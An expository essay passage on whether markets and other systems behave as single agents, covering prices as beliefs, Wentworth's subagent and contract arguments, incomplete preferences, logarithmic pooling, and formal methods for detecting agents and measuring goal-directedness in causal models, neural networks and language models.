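Two animals that forage separately hardly form a larger agent, but it is less clear whether they do once they start trading food. A market consists of many such traders. *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* asks what a market implicitly believes and what it wants. The first question has a clearer answer.

### Prices as beliefs

Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow costs 60p, and a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry costs 30p. Anyone can buy both for 90p and collect £1 whatever the weather. Traders who notice will keep buying both until the prices add up to £1, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. More generally, leaving interest aside, if no combination of trades guarantees a profit, there is at least one set of probabilities under which the price of every asset equals its average payoff. In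 the discussion under *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, Wentworth prefers this kind of argument to the usual von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem about expected utility, which takes probabilities as given.

The probabilities we infer from prices aren't quite beliefs. More than one set of probabilities may fit the same prices. If a share costs £10 today and will be worth £8, £10 or £12 tomorrow, any probabilities that make £8 and £12 equally likely are consistent with its price. Prices also depend on how much traders would value money in each outcome, as well as how likely they think it is. If a drought would leave everyone poor, a ticket that pays £1 in a drought could cost 30p even though every trader thinks a drought is only 20% likely, because an extra pound is worth more to them in a bad year.

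The price behaves exactly like a belief in the special case where each bettor maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, which Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock studied in a 2012 paper. The price of a ticket then equals the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose Ann thinks rain is 80% likely each day, Ben thinks it is 40% likely, and neither changes their mind. If each has £50, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs 60p. If it rains, Ann ends up with £66.67 and Ben with £33.33, so the next day's ticket costs 67p. If it stays dry, Ann has £25 and Ben has £75, and the next ticket costs 50p. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in Ann's and Ben's forecasts would assign rain the same probabilities. Past outcomes affect the price by changing how wealth is distributed, even though neither bettor's beliefs change.

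### Two traders with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued that a system nobody can exploit need not act as if it maximised a utility function, contrary to a common argument. Wentworth started by asking what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. Markets are hard to exploit because traders compete for any free profit, though a few firms have beaten them for years.

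Suppose two traders jointly hold one of three bundles of goods, $A$, $A^-$ or $B$. Outsiders offer to swap it for another bundle, and the traders accept only if both of them gain. They value the bundles as follows:

| | $A$ | $A^-$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| trader 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| trader 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

They accept only one swap, $A^-$ for $A$. Trader 2 vetoes every swap into $B$, and trader 1 vetoes every swap out of it. The pair therefore keeps $B$ if it starts with $B$, and ends with $A$ if it starts with $A$ or $A^-$ and eventually receives every possible offer.

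No single utility function $u$ reproduces this. The pair refuses to swap $A$ for $B$ or $B$ for $A$, so $u$ must give $A$ and $B$ the same value. For the same reason, $u$ must give $A^-$ and $B$ the same value. Then $A$ and $A^-$ also have the same value, and the pair would have no reason to swap one for the other.

A single utility function with a switching cost can fit every choice in the example, but not if we add a bundle worse than $A^-$. For the original bundles, let $u$ be 0 for $A^-$, 1 for $B$ and 2 for $A$, and suppose the pair swaps only for a gain of more than 1.5. Now add $A^{--}$, which trader 1 values at 0 and trader 2 at 1.5. The traders would swap $A^{--}$ for $A^-$ and $A^-$ for $A$, so if the switching cost is $c$, the utility of $A$ must exceed that of $A^{--}$ by more than $2c$. But the pair refuses to swap $B$ for either $A$ or $A^{--}$, or either of them for $B$, so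 the utility of $B$ would have to be within $c$ of both, which is impossible.

Wentworth interprets a missing preference as a real tendency to stay put, rather than a preference we haven't discovered. He argues that any preferences over a finite set of states, provided they contain no cycles, match those of a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the *order dimension* of the preferences, and here it is two. Cycles are excluded because an agent that prefers $Y$ to $X$, $Z$ to $Y$ and $X$ to $Z$ would pay for each swap and end up where it started with less money. This assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a little to swap. Gustafsson treats this willingness to pay as a requirement of rationality in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

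The result doesn't show that the system contains a committee. A third trader who ranks $A$ first, $B$ second and $A^-$ last could join the pair without changing any of its decisions, so we can't count the members by watching which trades the system accepts.

The same method covers choices that depend on the past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences become consistent if we treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states. In a market, the hidden part of the state is who owns what. But dependence on the past does not by itself rule out a single agent. The price of Ann and Ben's tickets also depended on past weather, and a single Bayesian would have set the same prices.

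The veto model also simplifies how markets work. In a real market, only the parties to a trade have to agree to it. If a mill buys a farmer's wheat and this raises the price of wheat, a baker who buys from the same farmer is worse off but has no veto.

### When a group acts like one consumer

Economists have studied a similar question about buying. Suppose one household always spends 80% of its income on bread and the rest on cloth, while its neighbour spends only 20% on bread. Together they have £100. If each has £50, their combined spending on bread is £50. It rises to £74 if the first household has £90, and falls to £26 if the first household has £10. Prices and total income are the same each time, so no single consumer with £100 would make all three choices.

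W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 when this problem disappears. Each household's demand must have the form

$$x_i(p,m_i)=\alpha_i(p)+\beta(p)\,m_i,$$

where $p$ is the list of prices, $m_i$ is the household's income, and $\beta(p)$ is the same for everyone. In other words, an extra pound must go on the same goods whoever receives it, although households can differ in what they buy before that. Total demand then depends only on total income, and the group behaves like one consumer. This is a strict condition. Poorer households generally spend a larger share of their income on food than richer ones, so an extra pound for a poor household buys more food.

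A weaker condition is enough for a group to behave like one consumer if the distribution of wealth never changes. With £50 each, the two households together spend half their money on bread whatever the prices, as one consumer with a suitable utility function would. With £90 and £10, they again behave like one consumer, but with a different utility function. So a group may have a utility function for each distribution of wealth but no single function that still applies when trading changes the distribution.

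In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that assuming individual consumers are rational puts few restrictions on a market's *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount they want to sell at given prices. If consumers are individually well behaved, excess demand has no jumps as prices change, stays the same when all prices double, and has a total value of zero at current prices. For any function with these three properties, we can invent a group of rational consumers whose excess demand matches it, as long as there are at least as many consumers as goods and no price is too close to zero. The invented market may have several equilibria, and demand for a good may rise when its price does.

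These theorems apply to invented consumers, so they don't show that real markets are this irregular. They also assume that we observe only totals. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that if we also observe individual incomes, data could refute the theory of rational consumers.

### Filling the gaps in advance

Four years after *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that traders with vetoes miss gains they could secure by contract. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates the argument with two friends who share a pizza, but it also applies to the two traders.

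Suppose that each day the pair starts with $A^-$ or $B$, with equal probability, and gets one offer. If it holds $A^-$, someone offers $B$, and if it holds $B$, someone offers $A$. Trader 2 vetoes trading $A^-$ for $B$, and trader 1 vetoes trading $B$ for $A$, so the pair refuses both offers. Before the day begins, the traders could sign a contract in which both agree not to use these vetoes.

| | final bundles | trader 1's average | trader 2's average |
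|---|---|---|---|
| vetoes | half $A^-$, half $B$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| contract | half $B$, half $A$ | 2.5 | 2 |

Both traders expect to gain, because they end up with $B$ as often as before but with $A$ in place of $A^-$. The contract also completes their joint preferences. Together they now prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $A^-$, so a single utility function describes them.

The simple contract fails if the pair starts with $B$ three times in four. Trader 1 would then give up $B$ too often, and trader 1's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If trader 1 gives up the veto with probability 1/3 and trader 2 gives it up for certain, the pair still ends with $B$ three-quarters of the time. Trader 1's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and trader 2's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

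A group can generally gain by writing a contract when it prefers one state to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. They show that if no three states fit this pattern, we can sort the states into sets of equally preferred states and rank the sets, which gives a utility function. They conclude that a group will keep writing contracts until a single utility function describes it.

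They present the argument as a sketch and list several of its assumptions. The traders must agree about which offers are likely, although traders who disagree may be able to bet with or insure each other instead. The traders must also consider future offers when they sign the contract, but judge each later offer without considering the ones after it. That is odd for a person, but it could describe a system whose preferences a designer or natural selection set in advance. Finally, bargaining must not break down, and the contract must be binding, because trader 2 would prefer to cancel it on a day that starts with $A^-$.

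The contract also helps only if the pair receives suitable offers. If they could always swap $A^-$ for $A$ directly, the contract would have no problem to solve. For some choices, the necessary swaps are impossible. For example, two castaways competing for the last place in a lifeboat can't take turns, because the one left out drowns.

Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that a market acts like one agent why they haven't become rich by arranging the missing contracts for a fee. A similar result in economic theory is that if people can insure against every event and agree on the probabilities, the market outcome maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights that depend on their initial wealth. But real insurance is far less complete. John Cochrane found in 1991 that long illnesses and involuntary job losses reduced American households' spending, which wouldn't happen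 if people were fully insured.

Hart and Halonen-Akatwijuka (2024), in *More is Less*, think the cost of writing contracts can't fully explain why they have gaps, because contracts often leave out events that the parties could easily foresee and describe. In their account, people treat a contract as a reference point. A clause about one event leaves less to argue about if that event happens, but it can make it harder to agree about events that the contract doesn't cover. If this account is right, some gaps would remain even if contracts cost nothing to write.

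### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

The disagreement is also about single agents. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. The two traders have a preferential gap between $B$ and either version of $A$.

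The standard argument against such gaps is that they can leave an agent with something worse than what it started with. Suppose an agent holds $A$, which it prefers to $A^-$, and is offered a swap for $B$, then a swap of $B$ for $A^-$. Since it has no preference between $B$ and either of the others, it may accept both offers and end up with $A^-$ when it could have kept $A$. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up $A$, it refuses $A^-$ and keeps $B$. He shows that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one.

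Rules like this can also help an agent make gains it might otherwise miss. Suppose an agent holds $A^-$ and knows it will be able to swap it for $B$ and then swap $B$ for $A$. It can take both offers without a contract because neither swap goes against its preferences.

Two traders with separate vetoes can't do this so easily. Once they hold $B$, trader 1 will refuse to swap it for $A$. Trader 2 can foresee this and will veto the first swap, so they stay at $A^-$ though both prefer $A$. To reach $A$ they need a binding agreement, whereas a single agent needs only a plan. A committee and a single agent with the same preference gaps can therefore behave differently when they look ahead, which weakens Wentworth's original claim that one can stand in for the other.

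One critic of Thornley's post objected to its title and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. If an agent will name a price for switching between any two worlds, and nobody can make it lose money through a cycle of trades, then its preferences contain no cycles. But such an agent can compare any two worlds, so the theorem assumes completeness and doesn't support it. The critic shared Thornley's doubts about completeness.

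Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal rule for choosing between whole plans, meant to protect an agent with gaps in its preferences from both sure losses and passing up sure gains. A commenter on this work objected that the agent in effect fills in those gaps when it settles on a plan. The objection has some force, since an agent that sticks to a plan may look from then on as if it had complete preferences. But those preferences are hard to treat as its goal, because they depend on which offers it expected. Different expectations could have led it to rank the same things differently.

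In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), one speaker says that competition eliminates systems that lose resources, but that there is no equally strong reason for systems to stop depending on their past. The other answers that they would stop in order to avoid passing up gains. In real markets, the pressure to avoid missing gains is probably weaker than the pressure to avoid losses, because a trader who is being robbed usually notices, while a group may never find out about a deal it didn't make.

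### Where a market ends

The two-trader example has a clear boundary because outsiders make the offers. An offer is an observation, accepting or refusing it is an action, and the bundle the pair holds is its internal state. The same boundary would work for a village that trades with its neighbours, but the world's wheat market has no outside traders, since anyone who wants to exploit it has to trade in it and so becomes part of it.

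We could instead draw the boundary around the exchange, the computers that match buyers with sellers. Its observations are orders, and its actions are completed trades and published prices. The traders then belong to the environment, along with everything that made the price look like a belief about rain. If we include the traders in the agent, its observations are whatever reaches any of them, such as weather forecasts and crop reports, and its actions include planting more wheat or shipping it elsewhere. Prices then become internal signals, like those that pass between neighbouring cells.

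Most of what a trader sees and does has nothing to do with wheat, so we would want to include only part of each person in the market. Wentworth's account of boundaries helps because it keeps only the information about a trader that matters to distant parts of the market, which is mostly their orders. Every trader can read the wheat price, but the price alone wouldn't be a natural latent over the traders, because two who have seen the same crop report have more in common than the price.

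A market's traders also change over time, and its goals may change with them. Critch's variables could follow the changing membership, since "everyone with an open order" picks out a definite group at each moment. But if trader 2 leaves, trader 1 will swap $A$ for $B$, and if someone who prefers $A^-$ to $A$ joins the pair, the group no longer accepts any swaps. A newcomer leaves the joint preferences unchanged only if they share every preference on which the existing traders agree. A flatworm can replace its cells and still regrow the same shape, but nothing makes new traders want what the old ones wanted. Turnover also limits the argument for completing preferences by contract, because future traders can't sign a contract made before they join.

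### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study how agents combine without any trading. They describe each agent $i$ by a probability distribution $P_i$ over a finite set of outcomes. The distribution represents both what the agent predicts and what it favours, and the agent's utility for outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$. They choose the logarithm because most neural networks learn by maximising the log-probability of their training data. A group with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1 has the distribution

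$$P(o)=\frac1Z\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This *logarithmic pool* is what we get by averaging the members' utilities and turning the result back into probabilities. It also gives each member a veto, since an outcome to which any member assigns zero probability gets zero from the group. (The theorems assume that nobody goes quite that far.)

An agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own $P_i$. With only two outcomes, two agents who disagree can't both benefit. Suppose they assign rain probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and pooling these with equal weights gives 0.79. The more moderate agent gains 0.11 bits because rain, which it slightly favours, has become more likely. The other loses 0.36 bits. If one agent favours rain and the other favours sun, both lose.

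With three or more outcomes, every agent can gain from pooling. Suppose one agent gives outcomes $x$, $y$ and $z$ the probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, and the other gives them 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1. In an equal pool, $y$ and $z$ each get about 0.01, because one agent gives each of them a very low probability, and $x$ rises to 0.98. Each agent gains 0.19 bits. With an ordinary average of the probabilities, each would lose 0.33 bits. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging never benefits one member without harming another, and compare it to picking a dictator at random.

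Other theorems describe how groups fit inside one another. If we replace a member with subagents whose pooled distribution equals that member's, and divide its weight among them accordingly, the whole group's distribution stays the same. But a member may gain from joining while one of its subagents loses, as when a company profits from a merger that closes its research department. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Splitting an agent into slightly altered copies of itself also can't produce a group in which every member gains. If such a group does exist, any distribution close enough to its overall distribution can also be split into members who all gain.

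The measure of benefit is open to question. An agent gains by this measure whenever its favourite outcomes become more likely, which may not require a group. In the three-outcome example, either agent could gain 0.29 bits by squaring its own probabilities and rescaling them, which is more than it gains from the pool. Ann and Ben's betting market is also a bad arrangement by this measure, because the price is an ordinary average of their beliefs. Yet both enter it willingly, since each expects to make money from the other.

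The decomposition isn't unique, which is a larger difficulty for anyone who hopes to find subagents in a real system. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution $P$ that gives every outcome some probability is the pool of as many different agents as we like. With two equally weighted agents, for example, one can be proportional to $P\cdot g$ and the other to $P/g$, where $g$ is any positive function that isn't constant, because $g$ cancels in the pool. The same result applies to a weather forecast. In stating the paper's scope, Lee and colleagues accept that the components need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained network.

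## Finding agents in causal models and neural networks

We can't identify the agents in a network from the probabilities it gives to outcomes, because Lee and colleagues' theorem shows that we can split those probabilities among as many agents as we like. We learn more by watching how a system responds to different inputs, and more still by experimenting on it. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers at DeepMind and several British universities published three procedures for using such evidence.

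### Goals against reflexes

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice between the physical and the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs $x$ and produce outputs $y$, and considers two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* picks whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each kind is a weighted collection of hypotheses that gives the observed outputs a probability, $M_d$ for devices and $M_g$ for agents. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

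$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. The device collection estimates from the record how often each move follows each situation, and the agent collection averages over all possible error rates.

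Suppose the triangle circles a block of four empty squares for 24 steps, always turning right. A device then meets four situations six times each and always responds to each in the same way. The formula gives each situation a probability of $3!\,6!/9!=1/84$, so the whole record has a probability of $1/84^4$, or about $2\times10^{-8}$. Now suppose each balloon lies diagonally across the floor, so that two of the four directions always bring the triangle closer to it. Half of the 24 moves are then good ones, and the agent collection gives the record a probability of

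$$\frac{1}{2^{24}}\cdot\frac{1}{25}\cdot\binom{24}{12}^{-1}\approx 9\times10^{-16}.$$

The device explanation wins by about 23 million to one.

If the triangle instead walks 24 squares in a straight line to a balloon, the agent explanation has a probability of about 1/100 (one in four for the right balloon, times 1/25) and the device explanation 1/2,925. The agent explanation is 29 times as probable, although "keep going" describes the walk just as well. This result depends on the small number of possible goals. With 4,000 possible goals, only one of them straight ahead, the device explanation would be 34 times as probable as the agent explanation.

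Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along several paths and calculated how surprising each path was under the two explanations. The table gives surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

| path | device | agent | probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | near 0 |
| straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
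| to a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | near 1 |
| turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | near 0 |
| towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | near 1 |
| random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The test classifies the path that switches from one balloon to another as an agent's only because its agent hypotheses allow the goal to change. If goals are fixed, the surprise under the agent hypotheses rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the test classifies the path as a device's. An analyst who assumes fixed goals will therefore mistake some agents for devices.

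The method treats a thermostat as a borderline agent, because its rule takes about as long to describe as its goal. A network that plays Go without searching ahead is as reactive as a thermostat, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. We can therefore call the network an agent even though we know it is entirely mechanical.

In a more general version, Orseau and colleagues consider all computable rules and goals, giving shorter ones more weight. Agent and device explanations then become hard to separate, because any agent is also a device whose rule includes a planner, and the planner adds only a fixed length to the description. Penalizing devices for their computing time would help, but it might make everything look like an agent, since agents' planning time is not penalized. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of each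 goal twice. That may be sensible, but it makes the boundary between agents and devices depend on a setting the analyst chooses.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues object that a test based only on what a system does may classify a rock as an agent if it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Their definition excludes the rock, because it wouldn't change to fit a wider pipe.

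To make this precise, they add a second layer to a causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on its causes. In their smallest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position ($X$) is the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise, and $U$ records whether the mouse gets it. The graph is $D\to X\to U$, and the mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule $\tilde D$, the ice $\tilde X$ (the number $p$) and the cheese's placement $\tilde U$ (the number $q$).

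The procedure changes one mechanism at a time and keeps the others fixed. It runs many trials with each change so that the mouse can learn about the change.

1. Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. The mouse learns to go right.
2. If we move the cheese so that $q=0.1$, the two probabilities swap and the mouse learns to go left. Its rule depends on the placing of the cheese, so we draw an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$.
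3. If we restore the cheese and change the ice so that $p=0.25$, going right again succeeds only 30% of the time. The mouse switches to left, so we draw an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$.
4. Next we hand out cheese without regard to where the mouse is. Changes to the ice no longer affect its rule, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. Nothing in the graph comes after the cheese, so there is no such test for $U$.
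5. Finally, we make the mouse's position independent of its choice. Its rule stops responding to the placing of the cheese, so it was responding because of what its choice could achieve.

An arrow that remains after step 4 but disappears in step 5 is *terminal*. If a terminal arrow runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, the first variable is a goal and the second is a decision. Here the only terminal arrow runs from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, so the procedure finds one agent, with decision $D$ and goal $U$.

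Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct graph if agents always respond optimally to such changes, we can set every mechanism however we like, and a few other conditions hold. They ran no experiments, and some of their worked examples break the conditions. In one of these, a robot helps a human whose goal it shares, and the method merges the two into one agent.

Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in cold rooms. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement. Similarly, a reinforcement learning training process is an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't once learning has stopped.

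The same reasoning applies to *E. coli*. Suppose we rewired its motors so that turning clockwise produced runs and anticlockwise produced tumbles. The cell would presumably swim away from sugar for the rest of its life, though its descendants might evolve a reversed signal. If so, the bacterium is an agent only together with natural selection. On this reading, its goal is food and filling its receptors is only a means, because selection would stop favouring cells that filled their receptors if doing so no longer led to food.

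### How much a goal helps to predict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a score instead of a yes or no. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's decisions if we assume that it pursues a particular goal than if we guess at random. Many systems pursue goals imperfectly, so we also need to know what an imperfect pursuer would do. For each average utility $u$ that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and its level of success. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of these policies, the score of a system with policy $\pi$ is

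$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D\Big(\ln\pi'(D\mid\text{pa}_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\text{pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$ and $|D|$ is the number of options.

Take an animal that chooses between two paths, one of which leads to food, and suppose it takes the better path with probability $c$. The best-predicting policy in $\Pi_U$ also takes the better path with probability $c$, so the score is

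$$\ln2+c\ln c+(1-c)\ln(1-c).$$

An animal that always takes the better path scores $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. One that takes it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. (In bits, the scores are 1, 0.28 and 0.) An animal that always takes the worse path also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give it a negative score instead.

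Doubling every utility or adding a constant doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Another theorem bears on Wentworth's idea of optimisation at a distance. If some intermediate variables screen a distant target off from a system's decisions, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. So a system that steers towards something next week must be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow. This means we can detect its goal-directedness before next week, but we may mistake tomorrow's state for its goal.

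Their experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent gets 10 points in a goal square, −10 on a cliff and −1 elsewhere. Wind blows it a square off course 30% of the time. They scored optimal policies twice, once for the reward that defined the task and once for the best-fitting utility function found using a small neural network.

| goal squares | score for the task's reward | score for the fitted goal |
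|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the target grows, more policies do well on the task, so doing well becomes weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the fitted goal stays high because the policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that includes only those squares predicts it better. (With one square, the fitted goal should score at least 37.8, but the search doesn't always find the best function.)

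So the best-fitting goal may differ, perhaps greatly, from the one a system has. In a second experiment, a policy that followed the task's reward but took a random action one time in ten scored only 2.4 for that reward, and 26.1 for the fitted goal. The other goal probably fitted better because the measure is based on the assumption that an imperfect agent avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, whereas this policy erred as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. An analyst who didn't know how the policy worked would have confidently reported the wrong goal.

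MEG compares a goal with random guessing and never with a good mechanical description. Suppose we treat "up or down" as a falling stone's decision and closeness to the ground as its goal. The stone always goes down, so it gets the highest possible score. The three procedures therefore disagree about simple systems:

| | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
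| falling stone | device | not an agent | highest score |
| reliable thermostat | borderline | agent only with its designers | highest score |
| trained Go network | agent | agent only with its training | high score for winning |

Only the middle column excludes stones without relying on a choice of priors, but it also excludes much of what people call agents unless we count their makers.

### The variables come first

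Each procedure starts from variables that someone has already chosen. Orseau and colleagues assume a "clearly identified system" with given inputs and outputs. Kenton and colleagues need a causal graph and a way to measure and change every variable in it. MacDermott and colleagues need to know which variables are decisions and which ones the goal may depend on.

Suppose a mouse always turns right, and the cheese is equally often on either side. Its score for getting cheese is 0, because it finds the cheese half the time, as a mouse moving at random would. Its score for being on the right is 0.69. If we recorded only whether the mouse got the cheese, we would conclude that it had no goal. If we let the goal depend on the mouse's own actions, every mouse with a fixed habit would get the highest score. This is the old problem that we can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour, even a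 rock's.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as an agent's decision or goal is frame-dependent, meaning that it depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. If we include all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the goal.

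This is a mild kind of frame-dependence. If we omit a goal from the graph, its causes are labelled as goals instead, and if we omit a decision, its effects are labelled as decisions. So someone who has the full graph can predict what an analyst with fewer variables will find, which provides a small part of the conversion rule that Abel and colleagues' argument lacked. But this only works for dropping variables from a list, not for getting from a table of weights to a variable like "the blueprint".

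The result of Kenton's procedure also depends on whether variables are labelled as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues draw the mouse example once with mechanism variables and once as an ordinary graph, and point out that the procedure finds an agent only in the first drawing, although both describe the same system. MEG gives both drawings the same score, but it considers only how the system behaves in its usual conditions. Two nearly identical policies can therefore get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the world.

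Which agents we find also depends on how detailed the causal graph is. One common design in reinforcement learning combines an *actor*, which chooses actions, with a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed graph of this system, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents: the actor, whose goal is to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic, whose goal is to predict accurately. In a coarser graph that omits the critic's predictions, it finds a single agent whose goal is reward. Both graphs are correct. But if we use the detailed graph and don't treat the actor as an agent, we may wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

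The procedures can still be useful, but something like a natural latent or a closed summary must first supply their variables.

### Testing language models

A score for goals about the text a language model produces would not be very informative, even though that text is the obvious variable to choose. As MacDermott and colleagues note, any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score. More recent tests instead give a model a goal and check whether the model pursues it.

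*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. A model that fails a long task may lack a skill the task requires, or it may have all the skills and not apply them. Suppose separate tests of each skill imply that a model could succeed 90% of the time, random choices would succeed 10% of the time, and the model succeeds 60% of the time. It has then achieved 50 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 63% of the possible improvement over random choices. A weaker model that could succeed at most 50% of the time, and does so, is more goal-directed by this measure because it uses all of its ability, even though it succeeds less often.

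The study applied its measure to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The test also measures only how fully a model pursues the goal it was given, so a low score could mean that the model has no particular goal or has a different one.

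*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests the agent's capabilities first, to avoid the same confusion between inability and lack of purpose. It then changes the environment in controlled ways and adds tasks with several goals, including some that matter only as steps towards others. The agent coped with intermediate goals and with changes that left a task equally hard, as we would expect if it was pursuing a goal. But harder tasks affected it, and so did irrelevant cues that looked like goals. In a maze, for example, such a cue might be a key that opens nothing. The effect of these cues counts against a stable goal, because even if the agent has a goal, we can't predict its behaviour from that goal alone.

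### Looking for goals inside the network

The same study also uses *probes*, which are simple programs, usually linear formulas, that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. It applies them before and after the model reasons in text, to test whether the internal activity contains information relevant to the goal at each stage.

A probe by itself can show only that a network's activity contains certain information. We could read a room's temperature from the voltage in a thermometer's wire even if the wire weren't connected to a heater. To show that the network uses this information, we would have to change the activity the probe reads and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. This would amount to running Kenton and colleagues' experiments inside the network, with the probe's output as one of the variables.

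MacDermott and colleagues propose a different search for future work, in which the utility function can depend on the network's hidden states and researchers look for the function that best predicts the network's behaviour. This would test many goals at once, including some that no researcher had thought of. But the hidden states of a large network can encode almost everything it is about to do, so a flexible enough function of them might fit any behaviour. Researchers would have to restrict the search to states that represent something outside the network, which again requires finding the right variables.

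*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behavioural tests nor probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. Both methods require that we can list the possible goals and specify each one well enough to look for it. Probes also require that a goal correspond to a distinct state of the model. These are fair objections to treating any single score as *the* goal-directedness of a system. But they don't establish the paper's conclusion, because a score can be relative to a chosen goal and set of variables without being arbitrary.

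### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

We might also look inside a network for beliefs instead of goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that in some settings an agent must have them, in a certain sense. If an agent can be given many different goals, such as steering its environment into a given state, and pursues each nearly as well as possible, then its policy contains an accurate predictive model of the environment.

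The proof recovers the model by giving the agent different goals and observing its actions. Suppose a stiff door opens with unknown probability $\theta$ each time the agent pushes it. We give the agent the goal of either pressing a red button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or pressing a blue button and then having it open more than $k$ times. A good agent presses blue if the door is more likely than not to open more than $k$ times.

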